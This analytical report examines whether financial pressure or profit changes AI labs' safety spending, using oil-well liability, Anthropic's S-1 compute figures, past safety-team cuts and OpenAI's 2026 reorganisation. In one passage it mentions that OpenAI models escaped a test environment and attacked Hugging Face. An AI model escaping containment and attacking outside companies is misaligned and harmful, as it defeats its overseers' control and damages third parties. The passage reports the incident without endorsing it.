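Bonds in the oil industry have often been too small. According to the Pulitzer Center (2021), they covered only a sixth of Texas's clean-up costs in 2015 and would have covered 18% of the cost of plugging New Mexico's orphan wells. The 2001 law reduced the problem but did not end it. *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars as numbers, depths, and costs rise* (Cowan, 2026) reports that the bill for Texas's orphan wells had reached a record $202 million by May 2026, with taxpayers bearing a growing part of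 it.

A firm can also avoid a future clean-up cost by selling the asset that will cause it. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) summarises a study of hundreds of thousands of wells in four states. Five years after a sale, wells that had stopped producing were 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged than similar wells that had not changed hands, and the gap was larger when the buyer was small. Some sellers may be passing clean-up costs to buyers who will never pay them, though small firms may also buy old wells because their lower costs can keep a well profitable for longer. A lab could do something similar by licensing a risky model to a start-up with few assets.

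A ring-fenced fund avoids this problem because the firm pays in while it still has income. A trustee keeps the money for one purpose, out of reach of managers and most creditors. Owners of American nuclear reactors build up such funds to pay for dismantling the reactors. The Ohio River Valley Institute's *Filling the Hole Part II* (2025) proposes fully funded accounts for new oil and gas wells and a central fund to plug old ones, at an estimated cost of $271 billion for all existing US wells. This is still a proposal, so it has no results yet.

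These funds suit costs that are certain to come, such as closing a reactor. They do less to prevent accidents, because money reserved for cleanup doesn't pay for inspections. It would make more sense for an AI lab to set aside money or compute for safety work during good years. A minimum compute share for safety would serve a similar purpose. But reserved money can't meet other urgent needs, and a lab close to failure would have a strong reason to ask for it back.

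Courts can also shift some clean-up costs onto lenders. A 2008 ruling against Apex Oil made it harder for firms to escape some clean-up duties through bankruptcy, which left less money for their creditors. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2022) found in *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* that lenders then charged affected firms more. Lenders also had a reason to press firms near bankruptcy to pollute less. But Chatterjee and colleagues found that safety got worse as lenders gained power over firms that had breached their loan contracts. Lenders may protect outsiders only when harm to outsiders also costs the lenders money.

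### How far the comparison holds

Insurers can set premiums for fuel leaks because leaks are common and similar. The US has about 6,300 new ones a year, according to the Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents?*. A leak at one petrol station also doesn't cause leaks at thousands of others. Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate premiums, and many AI failures could happen at once because millions of customers may rely on the same model.

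The worst AI harms could bankrupt the insurer as well as the lab. Suppose a lab has a 0.5% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and its insurer has $20 billion to pay claims. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the insurer expects to pay only $100 million, because it can't lose more than it has. A premium based on that payout would reflect only 2% of the expected damage. If the disaster killed most people or destroyed the financial system, even a well-funded insurer would pay nothing, and no bond or court judgment would compensate anyone.

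The pollution studies also provide little evidence about rare disasters. Cohn and Deryugina found some evidence that extra cash reduced spills that caused injuries or evacuations, but they found no link with fatal spills. Their data include only about 130 fatal spills, so they could easily have missed a real effect. A chemical company usually knows how to reduce its emissions and mainly has to decide whether to pay for it. AI labs don't yet know how to prevent some of the failures they worry about, so extra money might improve their safety less.

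Other differences suggest the effects could be larger at AI labs. American chemical plants face an agency that can order a clean-up and charge them for it. Xu and Kim found that a shortage of money raised pollution more where enforcement was weaker, and AI labs face much weaker enforcement than chemical plants.

A reasonable reply to these objections is that most AI harms so far have been ordinary, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot, fraud committed with a cloned voice, or a model's disclosure of a customer's private data. Such harms happen often enough for insurers to learn from them, and a single case costs far less than a large lab is worth. Courts can make the lab pay if victims can prove what caused the harm. The industrial evidence applies fairly well to these harms. It suggests that a lab short of money will allow more of them, and that liability and insurance can reduce them.

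Work on ordinary harms can also help prevent catastrophes. A system that detects fraud may also detect someone planning a cyberattack, and good security protects both customer data and model files. But if courts and insurers made labs pay only for ordinary harms, a lab short of money might move staff from research on catastrophic risks to work on ordinary harms, much as firms in Effah and colleagues' study appear to have cut workplace safety to meet environmental rules.

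## How much do AI labs spend on safety?

AI labs' spending on safety is hard to observe. The closest thing to a public figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6% of its research compute in one week of July 2026. With a broader definition of safety, the share could be much higher for the same work. Researchers who study factories and oil wells rarely see what a firm spends on safety either, but they can count injuries and spills. AI labs have no comparable record of accidents, so their spending matters more as evidence.

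### What Anthropic's prospectus shows

Compute is Anthropic's largest operating expense. It cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, when the company's revenue was $11.6 billion (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, describes this compute as "a single, fungible pool" that the company divides among research, model development, customers and internal use. Safety is not listed separately, but safety research presumably falls under research, and the systems that screen customers' requests for misuse under serving customers.

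Anthropic would have trouble reporting safety spending as a separate line because, according to a passage Gan quotes, it plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Gan used the prospectus to set some of the numbers in a model of safety research, but took the safety share from a separate Anthropic post. Gan concludes that labs don't yet keep the accounts an audit would need.

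A prospectus is also written for investors. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic used its prospectus to play down how much it would give up for safety, because it wanted to look like a normal company. If so, the lack of a safety figure is only weak evidence that Anthropic spends little on safety.

Using the accounts, Gan subtracts compute for paying customers from Anthropic's total compute spending. Paying customers accounted for at most 27% of the total in the first half of 2026, so at least 73% went elsewhere. The corresponding minimum for 2025 was 62%. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the total for the first half of 2026, which means at least $6.5 billion went elsewhere in that period.

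Besides research, that 73% includes compute for free Claude users and Anthropic's own staff, as well as some safety work. Research's actual share matters for Gan's main question, whether extra safety compute should come from customers or from capability research. If capability research has half of a lab's compute, moving one percentage point of the lab's compute from research to safety delays the end of the takeoff period by 0.11 months. If it has 65%, the delay is only 0.09 months. When research has more than 64%, it is better in Gan's model to take the compute from research, however much customers could use. Suppose paying customers used exactly 27% of Anthropic's compute, and free users and staff used another 10%. Research would then have 63%, and the better source would depend on how much compute customers could use once the research was finished.

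### Three labs' budgets

Epoch AI's breakdown for 2025 gives more detail, especially on MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish full accounts when they went public in January 2026. The figures are in millions of dollars, with each item's share of total expenses in brackets.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
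| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Research compute | 4,100 (42%) | 142 (45%) | 183 (59%) |
| Compute to serve users | 2,700 (28%) | 38 (12%) | 9 (3%) |
| Staff | 2,900 (30%), including other costs | 48 (15%) | 72 (23%) |
| Other costs | Included above | 86 (27%) | 48 (15%) |

Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimates somewhat speculative because they come from press reports of the company's own optimistic projections, but they seem to have been about right. They imply that serving users took 40% of Anthropic's compute spending. According to Anthropic's later prospectus, serving paying customers took no more than 38%.

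Estimates for OpenAI don't separate safety from other research either. Gan collected estimates that research and development took about three quarters of the company's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. A change that large can distort measures of safety as a share of research compute. If safety had taken a steady 3% of OpenAI's total compute, its share of research compute would have risen from 4% to 6%.

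### Six percent of one week

Anthropic's estimate covers July 13–20, according to EconoTimes, and Gan notes that it relies on best-effort labels. A single week can be unrepresentative because labs train large models in bursts. Suppose a lab uses 6 units of compute for safety and 94 for other research. If a training run using 40 of the 94 units ends and its chips switch to serving customers, safety's share of research compute rises from 6% to 10%, even though the lab is doing no more safety work.

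The estimate allows a rough guess in dollars. If 6% was typical of the first half of 2026, and all of the $6.5 billion of compute not used to serve paying customers went to research, Anthropic spent about $390 million on safety compute in those six months, or 2.4% of its $16.3 billion in revenue. If only half went to research, the figure is about $200 million. Neither figure includes safety researchers' salaries.

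METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), an outside assessment that drew on private company data, covers the same week. It agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A low risk in July doesn't show that 6% was enough, because much safety research is meant for models that don't exist yet.

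### Papers, people and results

Published research is easier to count than computing power. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to classify 378 blog posts and papers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind based on their titles. By 2025, the share devoted to safety had fallen markedly at Anthropic, risen at OpenAI and risen slightly at DeepMind. The fall at Anthropic surprised the author, who suggests that its product teams may simply have started to publish more.

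The count gives every publication the same weight, whether it is a short note or a report on an experiment that used millions of dollars of compute. It also misses unpublished work. A lab that discovers a new way around its own safeguards, for example, has good reason to keep the discovery private.

Staff numbers could capture unpublished work, but even Anthropic's total staff costs are missing from Epoch AI's breakdown. A headcount also doesn't measure how much compute each person gets. Suppose 15% of a lab's researchers work on safety but use only 6% of its research compute. If the lab spends $183 million on research compute and $72 million on researchers, roughly Z.ai's proportions, safety gets 8.5% of the combined budget, so the headcount makes its share look almost twice as large as it is.

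Anthropic also publishes safety goals with target dates. In February 2026 it set out to build an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives a completion date of October 6, almost three months early. This is evidence of progress, but it doesn't show how much Anthropic spent. The new system is automated, so Anthropic may now get better results for less money. A lab can also set itself easy goals, though Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it would reach this one.

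Independent scorecards, such as the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, avoid that problem because outsiders set the criteria. But grades don't measure spending either. A lab might improve its grade at almost no cost by publishing a policy it already follows, yet get no credit for expensive security work it keeps secret.

### Work that is both safety and product

Work that makes a model obey also makes it easier to sell. If a lab trains a coding model not to delete files without permission, it could truthfully count the full cost as either safety or product development spending.

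Some safety benefits come from people using a lab's product rather than from its safety budget. According to the foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), defenders used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws before attackers could exploit them. The same skill at finding flaws can also help attackers.

*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) seeks a definition under which limits on "capabilities activities" would slow AI progress even if companies relabeled their projects, and experts would agree on how to classify each project. Counting everything a lab does as capabilities work would meet both conditions but leave no room for safety research. The paper therefore exempts some "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development", and counts doubtful cases as capabilities.

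Like the strict rule Dean and Larsen propose, this definition is better suited to limiting AI progress than to measuring safety spending. It doesn't count safety work that also improves a model's abilities, and it exempts some product work along with safety work. Westover and Sheffield also treat work that needs little compute as negligible, so a researcher's year of thinking about how a model might deceive its users would count for almost nothing.

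In Dean and Larsen's example disclosure, the safety share was between 4% and 8%, depending on what counted as safety. A broader definition raises the share further. The table again treats all of the lab's non-capabilities research as safety work, and assumes that an eighth of the capabilities research, or 8% of all compute, trains models to follow instructions.

| What counts as safety | Share of all compute | Share of compute for research and classifiers |
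|---|---|---|
| Research that doesn't improve capabilities | 4% | 6% |
| The above, plus classifiers | 8% | 11% |
| The above, plus training to follow instructions | 16% | 22% |

A lab could therefore report any figure from 4% to 22% for the same week of work. A comparison between two labs means little unless both use the same definition and denominator.

The share can also rise because the lab has more customers. Dean and Larsen show the same lab after it has moved most of its compute out of capabilities research. The share of compute that serves customers grows from 19% to 51%, and the classifiers' share grows from 4% to 11%. The classifiers' share grows mostly because the lab has more requests to screen, even though the increase makes the lab look much more safety-conscious. For every 100 units of compute that serve customers, the classifiers use about 21 units before the move and 22 after.

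### Costs that no budget shows

Suppose a lab removes cyberattack material from a model's training data to make the model harder to misuse, and this lowers its score on a hacking test from 90% to 80%. Removing the data may cost the lab very little. The larger loss is in sales, because the model now fails twice as many of the test's tasks and is worth less to a security company that wants to test its own defences. Those lost sales don't appear in any budget.

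The size of that sacrifice doesn't show how safe the model is. Suppose the lab's previous model scored 30%. Without the removal, the score would have risen by 60 percentage points, and the lab gave up only a sixth of that gain. It made a real safety investment and still released a model that is far better at hacking than the previous one.

The accounts also leave out the cost of delay. According to Gan, Anthropic says in its prospectus that it has delayed releases and initially limited access to new models so that safety measures could keep up. To calculate what this cost, an outsider would need to know when each model was ready and how much it would have earned.

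Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about $890 million a week. If a new model would have raised sales by 5%, delaying it for six weeks would cost about $270 million in sales, which is within the range estimated above for half a year of safety compute. The final loss could be smaller, because some of those sales might only come later. The length of a delay is also a poor measure of how thorough the testing was. Two weeks with 50 testers and good automated tools may find more problems than six weeks with five testers, and a lab may delay a model for reasons unrelated to safety.

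### A third of the research budget

*Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) calls for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan reports. Anthropic's estimated 6% is less than a fifth of that share, but it covers only compute, while the proposal covers whole budgets, including staff. "Ethical use" may also include work, such as reducing bias, that Anthropic didn't label as safety. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% applied only to the compute it had secured by that date.

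Even so, the available figures suggest that Anthropic spends well under a third of its research budget on safety. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's research compute cost $4.1 billion in 2025. If the 6% also applied that year, safety compute cost about $250 million. If all of the $2.9 billion for staff and other costs was also research spending, the research budget was $7 billion, and a third of that is $2.3 billion. To spend that much on safety, Anthropic would have needed to devote 72% of its staff and other costs to it. Some of the $2.9 billion certainly went on sales, administration and ordinary research.

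A broad definition of safety narrows the gap. If 22% of research compute counted as safety, as in the last row of the table above, Anthropic would need to devote about half of its staff and other costs to safety. That still seems unlikely, but under this definition the answer depends on how the company classifies a few hundred million dollars of work, which outsiders can't check.

Current agreements don't require labs to publish their safety spending. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and agreed to let independent auditors assess their safety controls. Gan points out that the accord doesn't set an amount of compute for safety research.

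*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes regular reports on how a lab divides its compute among AI research, safety research and customers. Dean and Larsen explain how a lab could produce them. The lab would log every job, recording its chip-hours, who ran it, and which model and data it involved. It would then adjust for the different types of chip, sort the jobs into categories and add up the chip-hours in each. Auditors would have to check that the jobs they can see match the report, and that the lab has no chips they can't see.

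Labs have commercial reasons to resist full publication. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's assessment of its research speed, saying the information could help other developers move faster. Lifland would prefer the reports to be public but considers the audit more important. If labs accepted only the audit, a regulator could learn how much of a lab's compute goes to safety, but investors, customers and everyone else would still not know.

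## What have labs done when money ran short or models disappointed?

When AI companies in trouble cut back on safety, they usually move safety staff into other teams, release a model without the usual safety report, or shrink a safety group along with everything else. They rarely announce that they are cutting safety work to save money. The best-known cases since 2019 don't show a simple link between money and safety, because several of the companies that broke up safety teams had plenty of money but feared falling behind a rival.

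Twitter, Microsoft and Meta all employed people to look for harm from their own algorithms or products, though Twitter was not an AI lab and Microsoft and Meta do much besides AI.

| Case | Finances beforehand | What happened to safety work | Reason given | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | Donations too small for its plans | No visible cut, but investors gained a stake in its profits | It needed billions for compute and staff | It also wanted to offer staff shares |
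| Twitter, 2022 | Heavy losses and about $13bn of new debt | AI ethics team almost eliminated | Losses of over $4m a day | The new owner disliked such work |
| Microsoft, 2022–23 | Very profitable | Ethics team dispersed, then closed | Other teams would do the work | Hurry to sell OpenAI's models |
| Stability AI, 2024 | Nearly out of cash | Unknown | Costs had to fall | None needed for the layoffs |
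| Meta, 2025 | Very profitable, with a weak model | Fewer staff to review products for risks | Software could do much of the checking | Hurry to launch products |
| xAI, 2025 | Large losses, but easy funding | Safety report missing when Grok 4 came out | Little public explanation | Hurry to catch up |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Growing, with ample cash, but behind Anthropic | Preparedness team's work split by subject | Closer links between safety and model development | Tidying up before a share listing |

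### Safety staff and everyone else

A safety team can shrink because the whole company did, so cuts to safety staff mean little unless compared with cuts to other staff. The best numbers come from Twitter, where Elon Musk dismissed about half the employees a week after buying the company in October 2022. Yoel Roth, then its head of trust and safety, said the layoffs cut only about 15% of that department. But the small team that studied bias in Twitter's algorithms lost almost all its members.

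Australia's online safety regulator reported in January 2024 that Twitter's trust and safety staff had fallen by 30% since Musk's takeover, and that the number of engineers among them had fallen by 80%, from 279 to 55. Musk said he had cut the whole workforce by about 80%. The comparison is rough because the regulator's total includes contractors and Musk's figure probably doesn't, but safety staff probably became a larger share of the workforce even as their number fell. Twitter kept a larger share of the moderators who removed abusive posts, which advertisers notice within hours, than of the engineers who built safety tools. This fits the theory that companies protect the kinds of safety work that customers can see because they care about their reputation.

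The newsletter Platformer reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had cut an ethics team from about 30 people at its peak to seven, then closed it. The company as a whole was cutting less than 5% of its jobs. This is weak evidence that Microsoft singled out safety, because most of the original team had moved to other parts of the company. Microsoft said a few weeks later that nearly 350 of its people worked on responsible AI, about a third of them full-time. Microsoft was too profitable for a shortage of money to explain the closure. According to Platformer, an executive had told the team that the company's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers.

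Meta was also rich when its Llama 4 model disappointed developers in April 2025. It responded by spending more, including $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI. That October it cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, though not from its newest research group, and separately cut staff who reviewed products for privacy and other risks. This fits the behavioural theory that a firm with ample resources takes more risk when it misses a target. However, Meta had been planning for months to automate risk reviews, and it might have done so even if Llama 4 had succeeded.

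Stability AI, which makes image generators, is the clearest case of an AI lab running out of cash. The Information reported that in the first quarter of 2024 it had revenue of less than $5 million, lost more than $30 million and owed suppliers close to $100 million. It laid off about a tenth of its staff but did not say how many of them worked on safety. It had released its main models for download, so anyone could run them without its supervision. A lab that releases its models this way has little monitoring to cut, and it can't recall a dangerous model even if someone rescues the lab financially.

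xAI's case involves documentation rather than staff. When it released Grok 4 in July 2025, it didn't publish the customary report on safety tests, and researchers at rival labs criticised it. A report followed in August. xAI was losing a great deal of money but had just raised $10 billion, so it could have afforded to write the report on time.

The effect of OpenAI's shortage in 2019 was slower and harder to judge. OpenAI had begun as a non-profit, but donors had given it far less than the $1 billion they first pledged, so it created a company that could pay investors up to 100 times their money. Microsoft invested $1 billion. OpenAI did not visibly cut safety work, and it spent nine months of that year releasing GPT-2 in stages because it worried about misuse. Without outside money, it might have had no advanced models to make safe. But the new company also gave investors a lasting reason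 to want faster sales.

These cases are a biased sample because journalists write about safety teams that close but rarely about ones that survive a bad year. The cases show how companies cut safety work, but not how often financial trouble leads them to do it.

### OpenAI's reorganisation in July 2026

OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was $24 billion at the end of 2025, and Anthropic's was $9 billion. Anthropic had reached $47 billion by May 2026, while OpenAI was at about $40 billion in mid-August. These figures come from a Financial Times report that the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn summarised, with a warning that the two companies count revenue differently. Most of OpenAI's $16 billion of growth came from GPT-5.6, which was only five weeks old, so OpenAI must have added less than $8 billion in the months before its release. OpenAI was growing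 when it reorganised its safety work, but Anthropic had overtaken it by a wide margin.

The first change came in early July, when OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice-president of research and safety, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. OpenAI had made a similar change less than two years earlier (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*).

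At the end of the month, according to the Financial Times, OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm and designed ways to contain them. Senior staff on other teams divided up subjects such as biological risk and cybersecurity. The team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, moved to researching the dangers of AI that improves itself.

OpenAI disputes this. A spokesperson told Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*), "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that the research leaders for each subject all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. OpenAI and the newspaper agree that the work was divided by subject, but disagree about whether what remains is a team. Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost a job, so safety spending may not have changed.

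The division could still make the work less effective. Suppose a model is slightly too weak to worry either the biology or the cybersecurity specialists. A criminal might combine its abilities in both fields, using it to break into a laboratory's computers and then to follow the methods stored there. Someone has to put both groups' results together and have the authority to delay the release. OpenAI says that person is Jain. Outsiders can't tell how much time and staff she has for this, or how independent she is, since the leader of her organisation is also responsible for research.

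Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that stronger models needed stronger safeguards and that the company was integrating research, safety and security more deeply into model development. That explanation is plausible. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so OpenAI had reason to want safety staff closer to the people who train models. In August it also paused some training, which a company interested only in catching up would be unlikely to do.

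Some investors saw the reorganisation as ordinary tidying before a share listing, which OpenAI had quietly put off until 2027. The company had reorganised nearly five times that year, and the upheaval extended beyond safety, with the chief revenue officer among the executives who left. But OpenAI also lost several experienced people who had worked on safety or ethics, and people familiar with the company told the Financial Times that this was worrying. Such departures reduce what a safety budget can achieve when newcomers have to relearn what their predecessors knew.

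A shortage of cash is the least likely explanation. Staff had recently sold nearly $7 billion of OpenAI shares at a price that valued the company at $852 billion, and a firm desperate to save money would not have kept everyone on the payroll. The case is weak evidence that OpenAI cut its safety investment, and somewhat better evidence that a lab under pressure from a rival will make its safety staff less independent. The same change could also help safety staff if model developers listen to them more.

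### The slowdown that followed

After GPT-6 sold well in September, OpenAI expected annualised revenue to reach $70 billion or more by the end of the year. It released GPT-6.2 on November 17, but at the end of the month the figure was still about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier. Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports that OpenAI expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, 80% more than planned, and had cut the target for its funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion. By November 6 it had raised about $11 billion.

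Growth had not reduced OpenAI's losses relative to its revenue, either. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cites a report that OpenAI lost about $1.22 for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter. Its third-quarter operating loss works out to about $1.35 per dollar, on revenue of roughly $10 billion.

Even so, OpenAI held $130 billion at the end of September. That will last about three years if it uses $11 billion in the last quarter of 2026 and then $40 billion a year, the amount it forecasts for 2027. If it was counting on $70 billion of revenue a year but earns only $50 billion, and changes nothing else, the money will last about two years.

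So far OpenAI has looked for more revenue. It expanded its deals with Amazon's cloud business and the software company Salesforce, and reversed a decision to stop supplying models to the coding company Cursor. Neither 虎嗅网 nor Forlini reports any cuts to safety work. But the slowdown was only two months old, and spills caused by neglected equipment tend to come the year after a cash shortage, so any effect on safety may not have shown yet.

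### Contracts that work like debt

Labs have taken on relatively little ordinary debt, but their commitments to buy or rent enormous amounts of compute also act as leverage. OpenAI has committed about $750 billion by the end of the decade, nearly six times its cash, according to the Korean report *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026).

Anthropic's commitments rose from roughly $800 billion in its October filing to $900.9 billion in a November 10 amendment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. The total excludes a further $150 to $175 billion in expected compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

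The largest total isn't the best measure of the pressure on Anthropic. The company owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses their capacity, but Sean (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that it pays only as they deliver that capacity. If a data centre opens a year late, Anthropic pays a year later. It can also leave some contracts early, such as the one with SpaceX.

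Anthropic's customers have committed to far less spending than Anthropic has. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future services as of June. That would cover about 15% of the $70.7 billion due in a single year. Anthropic can narrow this gap by signing customers to longer contracts with minimum payments, but it offers discounts for those contracts.

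Even a fast-growing lab can have little profit to absorb a bad surprise. In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue rose 46% to $17 billion, after more than doubling the quarter before, but its operating profit of $974 million became an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the change to extra compute that Anthropic rented for short periods.

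### What a 30% shortfall would do

Suppose a lab expects $100 billion of revenue next year and plans to spend all of it. Contracts fix $70 billion of that spending. The lab can still change the other $30 billion, which pays for staff, outside testers, security, short-term compute and other expenses. These numbers are invented, but the fixed payments are close to Anthropic's. If revenue is 30% lower than expected, the lab receives $70 billion and owes all of it to suppliers. Without savings or new investors, it would have to cut all of its other spending.

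If contracts fix a share f of a lab's planned spending and revenue falls short by a share d of that spending, the lab must cut the rest by d/(1 − f), up to 100%. Savings reduce the cut in proportion to how much of the shortfall they cover.

| Share of spending fixed by contract | Cut to other spending without savings | Cut if savings fill half the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 15% |
| 40% | 50% | 25% |
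| 70% | 100% | 50% |

Anthropic could fill the whole gap for at least a year. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that it had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before its share sale raised another $81 billion. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that it plans around a growth scenario near the tenth percentile, meaning it expects to grow faster than that about nine times in ten. A longer shortfall would be more dangerous, because Anthropic's commitments after the first year average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030, and it will need much more revenue to keep the same margin for error.

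A 30% shortfall in the third quarter would have cost Anthropic $5.1 billion, almost exactly what it spent on short-term compute. It could have offset most of that loss by renting less short-term compute, unless paying customers were using those chips.

A shortfall would affect some kinds of safety work much more than others. Compute for safety research may be the least threatened, because the lab has to pay for contracted chips even if they sit idle. In the earlier example based on Anthropic, paying customers use 27% of the lab's compute and research uses 63%, with 6% of the research compute going to safety. If customers used 30% less, they would free about 8% of the lab's compute. Safety research uses just under 4%, so the lab could triple safety's compute without buying more chips. But if revenue falls because a price war forces the lab to cut prices, customers may use as many chips as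 before and free none.

The lab would also be tempted to use the spare chips to train a model that wins its customers back. It would still need people to run the safety experiments, but it could cut staff to save money. A lab waiting for a new product to restore its sales also loses more from six extra weeks of testing. A steady share of compute therefore wouldn't prove that safety work had not been cut.

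### How trouble could spread between companies

One lab's bad year can hurt the whole industry because the companies that supply the labs also lend to them, invest in them or guarantee their contracts. Suppose a cloud company borrows $50 billion to build data centres that a lab has promised to rent. If the lab's sales disappoint, lenders doubt that it will keep its promise and charge the cloud company more for its next loan. The cloud company then builds less and orders fewer chips, so the chipmaker earns less and has less to invest in labs, including labs whose sales are fine.

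Lenders already see labs as risky tenants. Epoch AI explains that lenders would normally charge Anthropic more because, despite its very fast growth, it has no long record of steady income. Google and Broadcom, which profit when labs use Google's chips, provide financial backing that lenders trust. This makes compute cheaper for Anthropic but exposes the two larger companies to losses if it fails. Guarantors can also reduce their support. Wallstreetcn reported in August that Nvidia had cut its guarantees for OpenAI's data centres from $250 billion to less than $120 billion.

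The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one area is increasingly likely to spread to another. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. That is over twice as much as the year before and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) puts the cloud companies' total exposure at just over $4 trillion, a figure that includes leases and guarantees as well as debt and is not a forecast of losses.

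On December 4, after the news of OpenAI's slowdown, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI data centres, fell 12%. Nvidia fell 8%, though its chief executive's Senate testimony the day before probably contributed. Anthropic's shares barely moved, so investors seem to have seen the slowdown as more of a problem for OpenAI and its suppliers than for rival labs.

A funding crunch could also begin outside AI. The Bank's report describes higher energy prices, rising interest rates and doubts about government debt, any of which could make investors less willing to fund data centres. Even a lab with excellent models might then lose its funding. That would resemble the credit freeze of 2007, after which injuries and spills rose at firms that happened to have a lot of debt coming due.

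### Does a slump buy time?

One view is that a funding slump could make AI safer overall, even if every lab dismissed some of its safety staff. With little funding, labs may train fewer very large models, and safety researchers may have longer to prepare for each one. Rivals with less money also put less pressure on one another to release models early.

A slump can increase the total safety work done before the next generation of models, even if labs cut safety staff. Suppose 100 researchers have two years before those models arrive, or 200 person-years of work. If a slump reduces the team to 80 but delays the models by a year, the team has 240 person-years. More generally, if a slump stretches the schedule by a factor g, labs can cut up to a fraction 1 − 1/g of their safety staff before total preparation falls. That is one third of the staff if the schedule becomes 1.5 times as long, and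 half if it doubles.

This counts only preparation for future models. Existing models stay in use, and a lab that dismisses the people who watch for misuse exposes the public to more harm in every month of the slump. A longer takeoff period also leaves more months for something to go wrong, so doubling its length reduces the total risk only if the average monthly hazard falls by more than half. For example, a hazard of 1% a month for 24 months would give a 21% chance of catastrophe. If the period doubled and the extra research lowered the average hazard to 0.4% a month, the chance would fall to 17%. If the hazard fell only to 0.6%, the chance would rise to 25%.

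Slower progress may well make AI safer, since much of the hazard presumably comes from models more capable than anyone understands, and people would have more time to understand them. But some safety problems appear only in stronger models, and more time studying weaker ones may not solve them.

A slump may also slow progress less than it reduces revenue. Labs have already committed to years of new compute, and they can use idle chips for research. A lab short of money might find a cheaper way to train models, or spend all its remaining money on one large training run. The argument that a slump slows progress is strongest if a wide financing crunch stops companies from building data centres, because then every lab has less compute than it planned.

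It is weakest when a single lab disappoints its customers. OpenAI's slowdown did not stop Anthropic or Google from developing new models, and OpenAI's own research may not have slowed. On the day GPT-6.2 came out, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman called it very intelligent but admitted that the company had a lot of work to do to make its models easier to use.

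## Do large profits lead labs to spend more on safety?

A profitable lab can afford more safety work than a struggling one, but it also loses more money for every week it holds a model back. Profits can encourage caution, by paying for extra testing and giving the lab future earnings to protect, or discourage it, because a rival may win those profits if the lab slows down. Both effects can occur in the same lab. Since 2023, rich and fast-growing labs have sometimes given up sales when the cost was limited and they had other models to sell. They have been worse at keeping promises that became more expensive as they succeeded.

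### How profitable is Anthropic?

Anthropic had to disclose its accounts before listing its shares in November 2026, so it is the easiest lab to examine. The table combines figures from Rijo, Tully and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The first-quarter column is the half-year total minus the second quarter.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
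|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7bn | $11.6bn | $17.0bn |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.7bn | +$1.0bn | −$0.6bn |
| Operating margin | −35% | 8% | −3% |
| Adjusted operating margin | About −12% | 19% | 15% |

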